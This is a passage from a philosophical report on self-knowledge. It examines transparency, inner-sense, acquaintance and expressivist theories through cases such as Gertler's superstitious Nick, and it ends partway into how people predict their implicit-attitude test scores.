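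In *Memory and Self-Knowledge*, Winokur follows a suggestion by Ben Sorgiovanni and uses this case to defend transparency. The psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished *episodic memory*, in which a person recalls her own past experiences, from *semantic memory*, in which she recalls only the information. Winokur thinks semantic memories simply are stored beliefs. If so, a person can attend to a fact about Denmark by remembering it, without making a new judgment that might replace her old belief.

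But a thought that comes to mind isn't always a memory. When someone hears the words "the capital of Australia", she may think of Sydney only because it is famous. To tell a memory from a guess or a fantasy, she would apparently have to examine her own thoughts, which transparency was supposed to make unnecessary. Winokur replies that people rely on semantic memory so heavily that they are entitled to treat such thoughts as memories. As Winokur admits, this doesn't explain how a person can know that a thought is a memory, because she may be entitled to assume it and still be wrong.

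Shah and Velleman describe a simpler way to find out what one already believes. A person asks herself whether p and notices what she is spontaneously inclined to answer. She must not reason about it, since reasoning might change the belief she is trying to discover. They add that her first thought may still mislead her. Some evidence suggests that reflection can interfere. *Self-Knowledge: Its Limits, Value, and Potential for Improvement* (Wilson and Dunn, 2004) describes a study in which people judged whether good and bad traits applied to them. Their judgments agreed with an indirect measure of self-esteem only when they answered quickly or while doing another task.

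Working out what you believe from what you are inclined to say is less transparent than it looks, because it resembles the self-interpretation that Ryle and Bem described. On Byrne's account, a person asked whether she believes that Copenhagen is the capital of Denmark has to start from the fact that it is, not from her inclination to say so. She would give the same answer either way, so correct answers about stored beliefs can't show which method people use.

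### Nick and the salt

Gertler's best-known example is Nick, who grew up believing that spilling salt brings bad luck unless one immediately drops a pinch over one's shoulder. As an adult, he regards this as pure superstition and knows that people often spill salt without suffering any misfortune. But whenever he spills some, he feels a sense of doom and finds himself dropping a few grains over his shoulder. When he is in a self-destructive mood, he deliberately spills salt and skips the ritual, as someone else might drive too fast.

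Gertler thinks that a person believes spilling salt brings bad luck if he meets three conditions, other things being equal:

1. When he wants to avoid bad luck, he tries not to spill salt.
2. When he wants to attract bad luck, he tries to spill it.
3. When he wants to avoid bad luck and thinks he has spilled salt, he feels afraid.

Nick meets all three. But if he asks himself whether spilling salt brings bad luck, he will go over the evidence, answer firmly that it doesn't, and say he believes it is harmless, without discovering his superstition.

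Nick can discover this belief by imagining salt falling from a shaker in his hand. He feels full of foreboding and has a strong urge to throw some over his shoulder. He concludes, "I guess I still believe that spilling salt brings ..." Katherine did much the same when she imagined a newborn baby. Nick never considers whether spilling salt *does* bring bad luck, so he isn't using the transparency procedure.

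Schultheiss and Brunstein (1999) found some evidence that imagination can help people in this way. Wilson and Dunn report that the researchers measured people's desire for power indirectly, then put them in situations that might arouse it, such as a competitive video game. Beforehand, some participants listened to a detailed description of the situation and imagined how they would feel. Their conscious motives in the situation corresponded closely to the indirect measure, while those of the control group were unrelated to it. Wilson and Dunn call this evidence suggestive. It concerns motives rather than beliefs, and Nick also has to work out what his foreboding means, since a vivid image can frighten even someone who doesn't believe it.

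### Lucy and the reasons that come to mind

Gertler's other main example is Lucy, who has long believed that she will eventually marry her partner, Schroeder. When someone asks what she thinks the future holds for them, she considers whether Schroeder would make a good husband. She happens to be worried about money, so she thinks of his poor financial prospects, which result from his obsession with playing the piano. "I doubt we'll ever marry," she says. Nick's superstition conflicts with his evidence, whereas Lucy's evidence as a whole supports her old belief. Money matters little to her. Her doubt is misplaced because the part of her evidence that came to mind was unrepresentative.

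Gertler based this example loosely on a study by Timothy Wilson and Dolores Kraft (1993), who asked people to think about why they felt as they did about their partners. Wilson and Kraft argued that people tend to give reasons that are plausible, come to mind easily and are easy to put into words. These reasons may not be the real causes of their feelings, and may suggest a different attitude from the one they had. People then often change their attitude to fit the reasons.

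Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) illustrate the process with someone who likes a painting by Monet. When she tries to say why, the easiest things to mention may be that some of the colours are unpleasant and a haystack is a boring subject, so she comes to like the painting less, at least for a while. *Introspection on Romantic Relation Generates Attitudinal Change* (2013) describes a similar experiment with 24 people who had been in a relationship for more than two years. Over three sessions they listed and discussed their motives for being in the relationship, and their attitudes towards it changed.

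It isn't obvious whether Lucy has lost her old belief or merely misreported it. In other experiments that Wilson and Dunn review, people's stated feelings predicted their later behaviour less well after they had analysed their reasons. If their attitudes had changed completely, their new statements should predict behaviour as well as the old ones did. So the old attitude may often survive unreported, or the new one may soon fade. Gertler allows that Lucy's belief might survive or change, and in either case transparency would fail to reveal her original belief.

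However, the people in the experiments had to explain *why* they felt as they did, while Lucy was asked what would happen. BEL requires neither an explanation nor a review of the evidence. Byrne could say that Lucy should have answered at once that they would marry, and went wrong only because she started deliberating. The experiments are more awkward for Moran, who thinks that people settle what they believe by considering reasons. The experiments also measured feelings, and although Gertler thinks the results extend easily to beliefs, a person can adore her partner and still doubt that they will marry.

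### Is Nick's superstition a belief?

A defender of transparency could deny that Nick believes his superstition. Tamar Gendler uses the word *alief* for a habitual tendency to respond to something in a certain way that may conflict with the person's beliefs. In one of Vidal's examples, someone standing on a transparent bridge 300 metres up believes that it is safe but has the alief that she is about to fall. In *The Revisability View of Belief*, Helton notes that many philosophers think a mental state must be responsive to evidence, in some sense, to count as a belief. Nick's sense of doom doesn't seem to respond to his evidence.

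Gertler replies that beliefs often survive contrary evidence, which psychologists call *belief perseverance*. She borrows an example from Eric Funkhouser about a devout young American who still believes that Christianity is the only path to paradise, even after realising that he would have been equally sure about Islam if he had grown up in Iran. But he also still *judges* that Christianity is the only path, so he could discover his belief by considering the question. Transparency fails only if someone judges one thing while continuing to believe another. Gertler's example of philosophers who conclude that nobody has free will, but can't stop believing that they freely choose their lunch, is closer to Nick's case. Belief perseverance may therefore be common while cases like Nick's are rare. Gertler also appeals to research on hidden biases. She considers these clearly a kind of belief, though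 other researchers dispute this.

A better reason to say that Nick has a belief is that he spills salt on purpose when he wants something bad to happen. A habit of flinching would not lead him to do this. His attitude combines with different desires to produce different actions, which is typical of belief. But Gertler invented this detail, and a real person might have only the sense of doom and the habit of throwing salt. "Alief" would then describe his attitude better, but he still could not discover it by considering whether salt is dangerous. Calling it an alief would therefore protect a theory about beliefs without showing that transparency can reveal aliefs too.

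Byrne suggested to Gertler that Nick believes spilling salt is *harmless*. Nick will say so when asked, and may argue about it with his superstitious relatives. Gertler agrees that Nick may believe this, but thinks he also believes the opposite, because some of his dispositions fit one belief and some fit the other. Nick's answer could therefore be true but incomplete. When he uses BEL, he goes from "spilling salt is harmless" to "I believe that spilling salt is harmless", which is correct. He is mistaken only if he also concludes that he does not believe it is dangerous. BEL does not license that conclusion, which would follow only if he could assume that his beliefs were consistent.

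### "But I believe that it does"

If Nick discovers his superstition and still thinks it is false, he can say, "Spilling salt does not bring bad luck, but I believe that it does." Philosophers call such statements *Moore-paradoxical*, after G. E. Moore. They can be true, but they sound absurd when people assert them about themselves. Someone might object that Gertler must have misdescribed Nick, because he could not sensibly say this.

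Gertler thinks that someone can express a present judgment that spilling salt is harmless while reporting a standing belief that it isn't. People often say similar things in therapy, for example when they admit they still believe someone wronged them although the evidence shows otherwise. They often then try to change the belief.

Shah and Velleman describe a passenger who reasons that her plane won't crash but remains unconvinced. She might think, "The plane will be safe, but I don't believe it." They accept that someone can have this thought but consider it irrational, because her reasoning has failed to settle what she believes. They would not criticise her if she had only wanted to know what she *already* believed and had failed to find out by asking herself whether the plane would crash. Gertler agrees that Nick is less than ideally rational, but thinks he may deserve credit for facing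 the conflict. This seems right, since Nick would be no more rational if he were unaware of his superstition.

Defenders of transparency can also say that Gertler expects too much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they may only want to describe *a* method of gaining self-knowledge that nobody else can use on the person. It then doesn't matter that Jim had no opinion until he raised the blind, since he still knows afterwards that he believes it is raining. Such a theory could be part of a *pluralist* view, on which people know different mental states in different ways. Nick would use transparency for Copenhagen and his imagination for salt. This reply is reasonable, but defenders who make it give up the claim that transparency explains people's privileged access to their beliefs in general. The reply also doesn't explain how Jim could have told his friend, truthfully and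 without looking out of the window, that he had no idea.

### Judging without believing

Even this more modest theory assumes that someone who judges that p also believes it. Cassam quotes an example from Christopher Peacocke that casts doubt on this. An academic judges, for excellent reasons, that degrees from other countries are as good as those from her own, but her hiring decisions and recommendations show that she does not really believe it. Cassam thinks this example is more convincing than the passenger's, because the passenger may merely be afraid that the plane will crash. It is also more convincing than Nick's, since fear may explain much of what Nick does.

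Vidal uses a version of this case against Byrne. A professor judges that foreign students are as good as local ones, but unconsciously believes that they are worse. Vidal argues that if the professor had no opinion, we would expect more neutral decisions. Because the unconscious belief does not respond to reasoning, the professor's judgment neither changes it nor produces the belief that foreign students are as good. But the judgment does lead the professor to believe "I believe that foreign students are as good." On Vidal's account, the professor has followed BEL correctly and ended up with a false belief about themselves, so BEL would not be self-verifying.

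Vidal's argument depends on denying that the professor believes foreign students are as good. That is hard to accept, since the professor would sincerely say that they are and would rely on this claim in an argument about admissions. Vidal attributes this behaviour to the professor's belief about their own beliefs, but people who argue about students aren't usually thinking about themselves. Annalisa Coliva and Akeel Bilgrami would say that the professor has two conflicting beliefs. One is a *commitment*, which the professor forms through deliberation and is rationally responsible for, and the other is a disposition outside the professor's direct control. On their view, the professor's self-ascription is true.

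Peacocke himself thinks that a conscious judgment can give a person a *reason* to ascribe the belief to herself. He says that judging is the fundamental way to form a belief, so someone who consciously judges that it is snowing has a reason to think she has the dispositions that go with believing it, such as putting on boots before going out. She doesn't have to notice that she has made a judgment, just as an itch can be a reason to scratch without any further thought about the itch. Peacocke doesn't claim that the self-ascription will always be true, and in the academic's case it is false.

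Nicholas Silins supports this view with an argument from Moore's paradox. If a person's judgment that it is snowing gave her no reason to think she believed it, she could rationally judge "It is snowing, but I don't believe that it is." Silins thinks that judgment is plainly irrational. Nick's judgment gives him a reason to ascribe to himself the belief that salt is harmless, and his foreboding gives him evidence of a second belief, so he is not a counterexample.

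Coliva objects that a person can't always tell what kind of thought she is having, because a judgment and a wish can feel the same. "Things will look up" might be either. Conor McHugh replies that judging has a characteristic feel whenever people have ordinary self-knowledge. If Coliva is right, a person would have to interpret her thought before she could safely use it to learn what she believes.

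Cassam raises a different objection. If judging that p makes it likely but not certain that a person believes p, then her judgment is evidence about her belief. She also needs what Cassam calls the *linking assumption*, that her beliefs follow the conclusions she reaches. So transparency can't explain how people know their beliefs immediately, without evidence or inference. This is a problem for Moran, who wanted to explain such immediate knowledge, but less of a problem for Byrne, who already says that people use an inference. Peacocke can reply that the judgment itself supports the self-ascription, even if the person never considers how reliable her judgments are.

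Cassam doubts that people know their beliefs immediately. He says that believing something differs from merely assuming it partly in how the state would respond to evidence. He asks how anyone could know, without evidence, that she would stop accepting a claim if the evidence turned against it. On his view, a person can know immediately what she is thinking or judging, because that is on the surface of her mind, but her beliefs lie beneath it.

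### Two definitions of belief

Smithies defines belief so that it can't be hidden in this way. He thinks Moore-paradoxical beliefs are always irrational. But if a person could have a belief without being able to know about it, misleading evidence about herself might make a Moore-paradoxical belief reasonable. He concludes that a rational person must be able to know of every belief she has. To explain how, he proposes that to believe something is to be disposed to judge it true when one consciously considers it. On this definition, Nick does not believe that spilling salt brings bad luck, and the academic does believe that foreign degrees are as good. Both should therefore find out what they believe by considering the question.

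The definition fits stored beliefs such as the one about Copenhagen well, but it ignores what Nick does with the salt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the definition nonstandard and suggests that views like Smithies's may not apply to the states people actually have. Lucy's case is also a problem for the definition. When she is worried about money, she is disposed to judge that she and Schroeder will never marry, but on another day she might judge that they will. Smithies would have to say either that her belief changes with her worries or that her judgments count only in certain conditions.

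Schwitzgebel thinks instead that believing something means having a pattern of tendencies to act, feel and think. Someone who has only part of the pattern is *in between* believing and not believing, and neither "he believes it" nor "he doesn't" describes him correctly. Nick denies that spilling salt brings bad luck when someone asks him, but he throws salt over his shoulder. He learns what he is disposed to say and argue by considering the evidence, and how he is disposed to feel and act by imagining a spill. If someone asked whether he believed the superstition, his best answer would be to describe both sets of dispositions.

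## Whether direct access extends to non-conscious states

Nick learned of his superstition by imagining that he had spilled some salt, feeling a sense of foreboding and working out what the feeling meant. With direct access to the belief, he could have known that he had it without any of these steps. Several theories hold that people know some of their mental states in this way. They disagree about what connects the state to the self-ascription, and so about whether the connection could extend to a state that a person doesn't know she has.

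If Rosenthal is right, a state becomes conscious once its subject is aware of it in a way that seems direct to her. Kate's distrust would then become conscious as soon as she had direct access to it. But we can still ask whether direct access could reveal a state that was non-conscious until then.

### Inner sense

John Locke thought that people have something like an "internal Sense" for observing what their own minds do. In the twentieth century David Armstrong described a "self-scanning process", in which mental states simply cause beliefs about those states. The process has no organ like an eye, and it doesn't work by giving people sensations of their beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Armstrong thought of it as a mere flow of information, so a person can gain knowledge from it without knowing how it works. He accepted that a scanner could in principle pick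 up someone else's mental states, by a kind of telepathy.

Nichols and Stich give a more detailed version in *Reading One's Own Mind*. They assume that to believe that Socrates was an Athenian is to have a representation with that content in one's "Belief Box". The box isn't a place in the brain. It stands for the causal properties that beliefs share and that desires, for example, lack. Nichols and Stich propose a *monitoring mechanism* that, when active, does the following:

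1. It takes the representation "Socrates was an Athenian" from the Belief Box and copies it.
2. It inserts the copy into the frame "I believe that ___".
3. It puts the result, "I believe that Socrates was an Athenian", back into the Belief Box.

The mechanism would treat desires, intentions and imaginings in much the same way. Nichols and Stich think it would be trivial to implement, because copying a belief doesn't require a theory of how minds work. People need such a theory only to reason about their mental states, for instance about what caused them. Nichols and Stich use this distinction to explain the mistakes that Nisbett and Wilson collected. The volunteers who took the dummy pill reasoned badly about why they had tolerated the shocks, but this doesn't show that they failed to detect what they believed.

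Nichols and Stich point out that people can report their thoughts accurately while sitting still, and take this as evidence that people can detect them. Psychologists have asked people to think aloud while multiplying 36 by 24, and compared what they said with the steps the problem requires. In another experiment, participants judged whether two letters, such as R and P, were in alphabetical order. They reported running through a stretch of the alphabet, and their reaction times correlated with the number of letters they remembered going through. Carruthers can accept these results, since he thinks people have access to their inner speech. The results also concern thoughts people were having at the time or had just had, not stored beliefs.

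The mechanism could in principle reach stored beliefs too. Harry's opinion of plaid ties is in his Belief Box even when he is asleep, so the mechanism could copy it without his having to think about ties, which the transparency procedure would require. It could also reach beliefs that a person would reject on reflection. Suppose Nick's Belief Box contains both "spilling salt is harmless" and "spilling salt brings bad luck". The three steps apply equally to both, so Nick should be able to report his superstition as easily as his belief that Copenhagen is the capital of Denmark, but he can't.

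So anyone who believes in an inner sense has to explain why some states stay hidden. The words "when active" might provide an explanation. The mechanism can't copy everything in the Belief Box, because its own products go back in there. It would copy "I believe that Socrates was an Athenian", then "I believe that I believe that Socrates was an Athenian", and so on forever. Something must therefore select which beliefs it copies, and that selection might leave out beliefs that are painful or that conflict with the person's considered opinion.

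The hidden state may instead be outside the Belief Box. Nick's superstition may be an alief, and Kate's distrust may be a collection of tendencies with no single representation behind them, in which case the mechanism has nothing to copy. It also has nothing to copy in someone who has never thought about bicycles on the moon. She can derive the belief that there are none and then detect it, but that representation is new.

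Nichols and Stich also allow that people sometimes use their theory of mind to ascribe beliefs to themselves, and that the result may conflict with the monitoring mechanism's output. They leave open which will guide what the person says. Before therapy, Kate's mechanism might have produced "I believe that my mother is unreliable", while her interpretation of her own affection guided what she said. But then Kate would have had a correct belief about her distrust all along, and we would need to know why she couldn't report that belief.

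Any of these explanations might be right, and each would make different states hard to detect. Until someone chooses between them, the theory allows direct access to Kate's distrust but gives no reason to expect it. Evidence that injury or illness can destroy self-knowledge without damaging other abilities would help show that a monitoring mechanism exists, but the cases from autism and schizophrenia are inconclusive.

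Smithies raises a different doubt, about whether such a mechanism would give people justified beliefs at all. People with blindsight deny seeing anything in part of their visual field but can guess correctly what is there when forced to choose. Smithies imagines a "hyper-blindsighter" with a reliable mechanism that produces true beliefs about her unconscious visual states, without observation or inference. He thinks these beliefs are no better justified than those of a clairvoyant who has reliable hunches about where the President is but no reason to trust them.

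If he is right, Kate's sudden conviction that she distrusts her mother would not be justified just because a reliable mechanism produced it. Armstrong's defenders would reply that reliability is enough. Kate could avoid the dispute by checking her conviction against her phone calls to her aunt, but she would then also be using self-interpretation.

### Acquaintance

A person who sees wet pavement in the morning can tell that it rained overnight, but only because she is aware of the pavement and a chain of events connects the rain to what she sees. According to *acquaintance* theories, which philosophers usually associate with Bertrand Russell, a person is aware of her pain without having to be aware of something else, and without a chain of events connecting the pain to her awareness of it. Many philosophers think that a pain just is how it feels, and so cannot seem different from how it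 is. A person attending to an itch can think "I'm now experiencing *this* quality", and the itchiness itself determines what she is thinking about.

William James objected that contact with a sensation isn't yet knowledge, because one must also classify it correctly. Giustina and Kriegel (2017), in *Fact-Introspection, Thing-Introspection, and Inner Awareness*, accept that people can misclassify their experiences, but distinguish being aware *that* one is hungry from being aware *of* one's hunger. Only the first requires the concept of hunger. Someone tasting an oyster for the first time can attend to the experience and appreciate what is peculiar about it before she has a concept for it. Giustina and Kriegel think this simpler kind of awareness may even be infallible, since it involves no classification that could be wrong.

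However, acquaintance needs something felt. Giustina and Kriegel limit their claims to what one's current conscious states are like. They exclude, for example, the dispositional belief that 13.9 is greater than 11.34. Nearly everyone who understands decimals believes this, but the belief makes no difference to how they feel while they are cooking or asleep, so they have no feeling to attend to. Someone who reads the two numbers may consciously judge that the first is greater. If conscious thoughts have a feel of their own, as David Pitt argues, she could be acquainted with that judgment, but it lasts only a moment, whereas she has held the belief for years.

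The limit also applies to some occurrent states. Someone with an unconscious anxiety may be acquainted with her tight chest and low mood, but she still has to work out that they come from anxiety. Acquaintance theorists can accept that she is anxious and that she can discover it, since they never claimed that people are acquainted with everything in their minds.

Smithies tries to extend direct access to beliefs that have no feel. On his *simple theory*, being in a mental state can itself justify a person in believing that she is in it. His example is his belief that Canberra is the capital of Australia. He keeps this belief, and the belief that he has it, while he is thinking about other things. He has probably forgotten how he learned about Canberra, and his stream of consciousness may contain nothing that could justify him in thinking that he has this belief. He concludes that the belief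 about Canberra must itself justify him in thinking that he has it.

Smithies doesn't extend direct access to everything in the mind. Linguists credit speakers with unconscious knowledge of grammatical rules, but people learn of these rules through science, not introspection. He says this is because a state is open to introspection only if its relations to conscious states wholly determine what it is. Since he defines a belief as a disposition to make a conscious judgment, beliefs meet this condition, including the one about 13.9 and 11.34. Grammatical rules do not. Even if a rule happened to cause a conscious sensation such as an itch, its role in processing sentences would still make it the rule it is.

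The test also excludes hidden attitudes. Smithies recognises that others may say Peacocke's academic believes foreign degrees are inferior, so he also describes her case with subscripts. She believes₁ that the degrees are equal, meaning she is disposed to judge that they are, and she believes₂ that they are inferior, meaning she is disposed to act as if they were. She has direct access only to what she believes₁ and has to infer what she believes₂ from the best explanation of her conduct, as her colleagues would. Smithies's conclusion holds whichever state we call the belief, which makes it more persuasive than his definition of belief.

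The simple theory concerns what a person is justified in believing about herself, not the psychological process that produces the belief. She may therefore have the justification and fail to use it.

### Could a rational person be self-blind?

Sydney Shoemaker thought that theories of inner sense had a more basic fault. If a belief and the awareness of it were separate and connected only by a causal mechanism, a rational person could lack that mechanism. This *self-blind* person would understand what beliefs are and be as intelligent as anyone else, but she could learn of her own beliefs only as an observer would. Shoemaker argued that no such person is possible.

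Parrott (2017), in *Self-Blindness and Self-Knowledge*, sets out the argument using Shoemaker's example of George, who is supposedly self-blind. George might have good evidence that it is raining and, from watching himself, good evidence that he doesn't believe it. It would then seem reasonable for him to say, "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." But George is rational and can see that saying this would be absurd. He also understands that he should answer yes to "Do you believe that it's raining?" exactly when he would answer yes to "Is it raining?" If he has only a hunch about where his keys are, he will say "I believe they're in my office." George therefore talks about his beliefs as everyone else does, and Shoemaker concludes that he isn't self-blind.

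Shoemaker's own view is *constitutive*. He holds that, for a rational creature with the right concepts, part of believing something is believing that one believes it. According to MIT OpenCourseWare notes on his later work, the belief about oneself contains the original belief, so people can't falsely believe that they believe something. Shoemaker says that people who appear to do so have contradictory beliefs.

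Shoemaker's view would give people a great deal of self-knowledge. Harry would know what he thinks of plaid even while asleep, because his opinion would bring with it a belief that he holds it. If Kate believed before therapy that her mother was unreliable, and was rational in the relevant way, she must also have believed that she had this belief. Shoemaker could say that she was not fully rational, in which case his argument doesn't apply to her. Or he could say that her self-knowledge was as hidden as her distrust, but then it is hard to see how it helped her.

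Kind (2003) replies in *Shoemaker, Self-Blindness and Moore's Paradox* that Shoemaker confuses self-knowledge with introspective awareness. George might know what he believes without being able to introspect it, because he has evidence about himself that Shoemaker overlooks, such as the fact that he has picked up an umbrella. Kind also argues that even if every rational creature can know its own beliefs, this leaves open *how* it knows them, which might be through an inner sense.

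Parrott accepts for the sake of argument that self-blindness is impossible, but denies that believing something must therefore include believing that one believes it. Two properties can be independent even if a certain kind of thing can't have one without the other. For example, sharks live in the sea without being warm-blooded, but a whale can't, because of the kind of animal it is. Similarly, the nature of rational people, rather than the nature of belief, may rule out self-blindness.

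To show how rationality could do this, Parrott imagines learning from his own behaviour that he believes his neighbourhood is unsafe. He keeps checking the locks, walks fast and looks over his shoulder. This is good evidence that he has the belief, but not that the neighbourhood *is* unsafe. A rational person takes her beliefs to depend on her reasons for thinking them true. If she could learn what she believes only from her behaviour, she would always have to allow that her beliefs might depend on something else. Parrott concludes that she must have some other way of knowing what she believes.

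Kate's discovery was much like the one about the locks, and Parrott doesn't say that such discoveries are impossible. A self-blind person would have no first-person access to *any* of her beliefs, whereas everyone sometimes lacks first-person access to some of their beliefs. Parrott also restricts the discussion to attitudes that respond to a person's judgments, which leaves out aliefs and perhaps implicit attitudes. So even if Shoemaker has shown that George is impossible, it doesn't follow that Kate had direct access to her distrust. Parrott thinks an advantage of keeping beliefs and self-ascriptions separate is that we can then easily explain how people come to be ignorant or mistaken about themselves.

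### Conscious states and commitments

In *Rationality and Acquaintance in Theories of Introspection*, Stoljar describes a less sweeping connection between rationality and self-knowledge, comparing people's capacity to recognise their conscious states with their capacity to avoid obvious contradictions. On this view, a principle of rationality connects the state to the self-ascription, but it applies only to conscious states. Someone who fails to notice her unconscious anxiety therefore hasn't violated the principle.

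Beliefs like Nick's are harder to place, because Stoljar counts a belief as conscious when the person attends to what it is about. When someone asks Nick whether spilling salt brings bad luck, he attends to the matter. If he believes that it does, his belief seems to count as conscious at that moment, and he ought to believe that he has it. But he denies having it. Stoljar could say that Nick is irrational, that Nick doesn't meet one of the principle's further conditions, or that the superstition isn't a belief. But it would be odd to call the superstition conscious when Nick can find it only by imagining a spill.

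Bilgrami (2006), in *Self-Knowledge and Resentment*, makes a stronger claim about a narrower class of states. He says that beliefs and desires are *transparent*, meaning that a person who has one believes that she has it, and that her beliefs about them have *authority*, meaning that those beliefs are true. (This isn't the transparency of Evans's procedure.) He holds that both features exist because beliefs and desires of the relevant kind are *commitments*, not because of luck or a reliable mechanism. To have a commitment is to be prepared to criticise oneself for failing to live up to it and to try to do better. Bilgrami argues that nobody could be prepared to do this without believing that she had the commitment. A review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* contrasts commitments with inner states that we might share with animals and very young children, and that we identify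 by their causes and effects.

We can use this as a test. Nick might be annoyed with himself for throwing salt over his shoulder, but he wouldn't reproach himself for forgetting to, so he is committed to the view that salt is harmless and not to his superstition. Before therapy, Kate might similarly have felt guilty about checking her mother's stories, but not about believing one. Coliva (2019) also allows that dispositions, unlike commitments, may well be unconscious. In *Self-Knowledge and Resentment*, Bilgrami extends transparency to dispositions, with a proviso about self-deception, so he doesn't treat every disposition as hidden. But his argument from self-criticism gives us no reason to think that Nick must know of his superstition.

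Even for commitments, the argument's conclusion may be too strong. A man might feel ashamed after telling a cruel joke and realise only then how much he cares about being kind. He was evidently ready to criticise himself before he had any belief about what he was committed to. Bilgrami could answer that the man already had such a belief but had never put it into words. That may be true, but the shame alone doesn't show that he had the belief.

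### Saying "I'm in pain"

The theories above all treat a self-ascription as a judgment about a mental state. *Expressivists* think it can instead express the state directly. Someone who stubs her toe may say "I'm in pain" instead of "ouch", without first having to judge that she is in pain. Nobody else can express her pain this way, which helps explain why people normally take her word for it. Unlike "ouch", "I'm in pain" is true or false. It is less clear whether it is also knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Finkelstein thinks this depends on whether knowledge requires evidence, since she has none and needs none.

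Finkelstein also proposes that a belief is conscious if the person can express it simply by ascribing it to herself, and unconscious otherwise. Harry can express his opinion by saying "I think plaid ties are hideous", so his opinion is conscious even when he isn't thinking about it. (It is still non-conscious in this report's sense, because he isn't then conscious of having it.) When Kate first says "I distrust my mother", she reports what she has concluded from her phone calls. She ascribes an attitude to herself, as Harry does, but her statement doesn't express her distrust, which therefore remains unconscious.

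*Finkelstein on the difference between conscious and unconscious belief* (2004) rejects this criterion and suggests that a belief is conscious if the person has ascribed it to herself without relying on evidence about her behaviour. That seems too broad. Kate first accepted that she distrusted her mother because her therapist told her so, before she had begun to watch herself. Lawlor's Katherine relied mainly on feelings and images. Neither had direct access to the state she ascribed to herself. Finkelstein's criterion describes Kate better, but it doesn't explain why she can express her affection and not her distrust. It identifies unconscious beliefs as those a person can't express the way Kate expresses her affection, which implies that she must learn of them in some other way.

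### Boghossian's problem

Paul Boghossian gave a general reason to doubt that people could observe their own attitudes. In *Content and Self-Knowledge* (1989), he argued that if the content of a thought depends on its relations to other things, it seems that we could not know our own minds. We can't discover an object's relations just by inspecting it. However closely a shopkeeper looks at a banknote, for example, she can't see who printed it, though this is what makes it genuine or counterfeit. (She may infer it from the watermark.)

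The same difficulty arises for the attitudes themselves. Wanting lemonade consists partly in being disposed to go to the fridge if one believes there is some in it, and believing that there is some consists partly in being disposed to be surprised if the fridge turns out to be empty. Someone sitting in an armchair can't observe what she would do at the fridge. Boghossian considered three ways in which she might know her attitudes:

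- **By observation.** This would not reveal the relations that make the attitude what it is.
- **By inference.** An observer can make inferences too, so she would have no privileged access. On some views of justification, she would also need to know the beliefs she was reasoning from, and she could not have learned of all of those by inference.
- **On the basis of nothing.** It is hard to see how this could be an achievement, or why she would be better placed than anyone else.

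Tyler Burge and John Heil reply that a person can recognise a state without identifying the relations that make it what it is. The monitoring mechanism shows how this might work for content. Whatever makes a belief be about Socrates also makes its copy be about Socrates, so the mechanism doesn't have to check what the belief is about. But it must also put the copy after "I believe that" rather than "I want it to be the case that". The Belief Box only depicts a set of causal properties, so the mechanism must somehow respond to a representation's causal role. The brain might be wired so that only representations with that role can reach the mechanism, which then wouldn't have to inspect anything.

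Pitt, by contrast, thinks that people can observe their conscious thoughts because each has a distinctive feel, and that this weakens the case for defining thoughts by their relations. His view doesn't explain how Nick could know about his superstition. The superstition has no feel until Nick imagines the salt, and the foreboding he then feels could have several causes.

Fred Dretske, Byrne and Lawlor accept that people use inference and deny that this deprives them of privileged access. Byrne's rule is available only to the person herself, and Katherine has feelings that her husband can't observe. Cassam goes further and uses the problem to argue for inference. According to MIT OpenCourseWare notes on his book, he reasons that knowledge of our attitudes can't come from observation or from nothing, so it must come from inference. This works only if Boghossian's three options are the only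 ones. Peacocke and Smithies would deny that they are, since they think a judgment or belief can itself justify a self-ascription without the person observing it or reasoning from it.

Whoever is right about ordinary beliefs, Boghossian's problem is most serious for attitudes like Kate's. Harry can call his opinion to mind, so Smithies and Finkelstein can explain how he knows it without inferring it from how he would behave. Kate's distrust shows in what she does but not in what she judges, and she can't yet express it. On acquaintance theories, Smithies's theory and expressivism, she can therefore only learn of it by inference, and neither Stoljar's principle nor Bilgrami's argument about commitments offers a clear alternative. Shoemaker would have to say that she already knew of it or was less than fully rational. Only on an inner-sense theory could she detect, without inference, a distrust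 that her own judgment contradicts, and nobody has yet explained why she failed to detect it for so many years.

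## How people predict their own implicit attitudes

Kate and Nick are invented, so nobody can check what they really think about mothers or salt, but psychologists can come closer to a check with real people's implicit attitudes. They can ask a person to predict her result on a test that measures how she evaluates something without asking her about it, then compare her prediction with the result. If the prediction is accurate, she must have known or worked out something about an attitude that she may never have noticed. Whether such evaluations are beliefs is a separate dispute.

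### From reaction times to a score

The best-known measure of implicit attitudes is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Greenwald and colleagues published in 1998. A person sorts faces and words as fast as she can by pressing one of two keys. In one part of the race version, White faces share a key with good words and Black faces share a key with bad words. In another part, White faces share a key with bad words and Black faces with good words. If she is slower in this part, researchers infer that she associates White people with good things more strongly than she does Black people.

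Gödderz (2023), in *Tell Me Your Biases*, describes how researchers turn these times into a score, called D:

$$D = \frac{\text{mean time (White with bad)} - \text{mean time (White with good)}}{\text{standard deviation of her times}}$$

Researchers calculate the score separately for the first and second half of each part and average the two results. Suppose a participant averages 820 milliseconds with the harder arrangement and 700 with the easier one in the first halves, with a standard deviation of 240. Dividing the 120-millisecond difference by the standard deviation gives 0.5. If the second halves give 0.4, her score is 0.45. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps people who are slow and erratic at everything from getting large scores for that reason alone. The score only compares the two groups, so someone who dislikes Black people could get the same score as someone who likes both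 groups but likes White people more.

IAT scores are also noisy. When people take the same test twice, their scores correlate at only about 0.5. If their attitudes haven't changed in between, even perfectly informed forecasts would correlate with a single set of scores at only about 0.71, the square root of 0.5. Some of the instability may come from real changes in attitude, in which case the limit is higher when people take the test minutes after making their forecasts.

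Researchers also dispute what the score measures. Gawronski (2019) warns that scores on implicit measures are not pure reflections of bias, and meta-analyses have found average correlations of only about 0.14 to 0.28 between these scores and behaviour. *Relationships between the race implicit association test and other measures* cites evidence that people can control or even fake their responses, and that race IATs and questionnaires may measure the same underlying attitude. So a person's correct prediction of her score doesn't show, without further argument, that she knows one of her attitudes.

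### How a hidden attitude could give itself away

The psychologists Wilhelm Hofmann and Timothy Wilson have proposed a *self-inference model* of how people learn about their implicit attitudes. They think of an implicit attitude as an association, for example between old people and something unpleasant. An association doesn't state anything, so nobody can simply read it off, and people have to learn of it from its effects. Suppose that Ruth, a young doctor, has this association. On the model, she could discover it in three steps:

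1. The association produces a cue. Ruth feels a slight reluctance as she opens the door to an elderly patient, or she stands further away from him than from her other patients.
2. She notices the reluctance or the distance.
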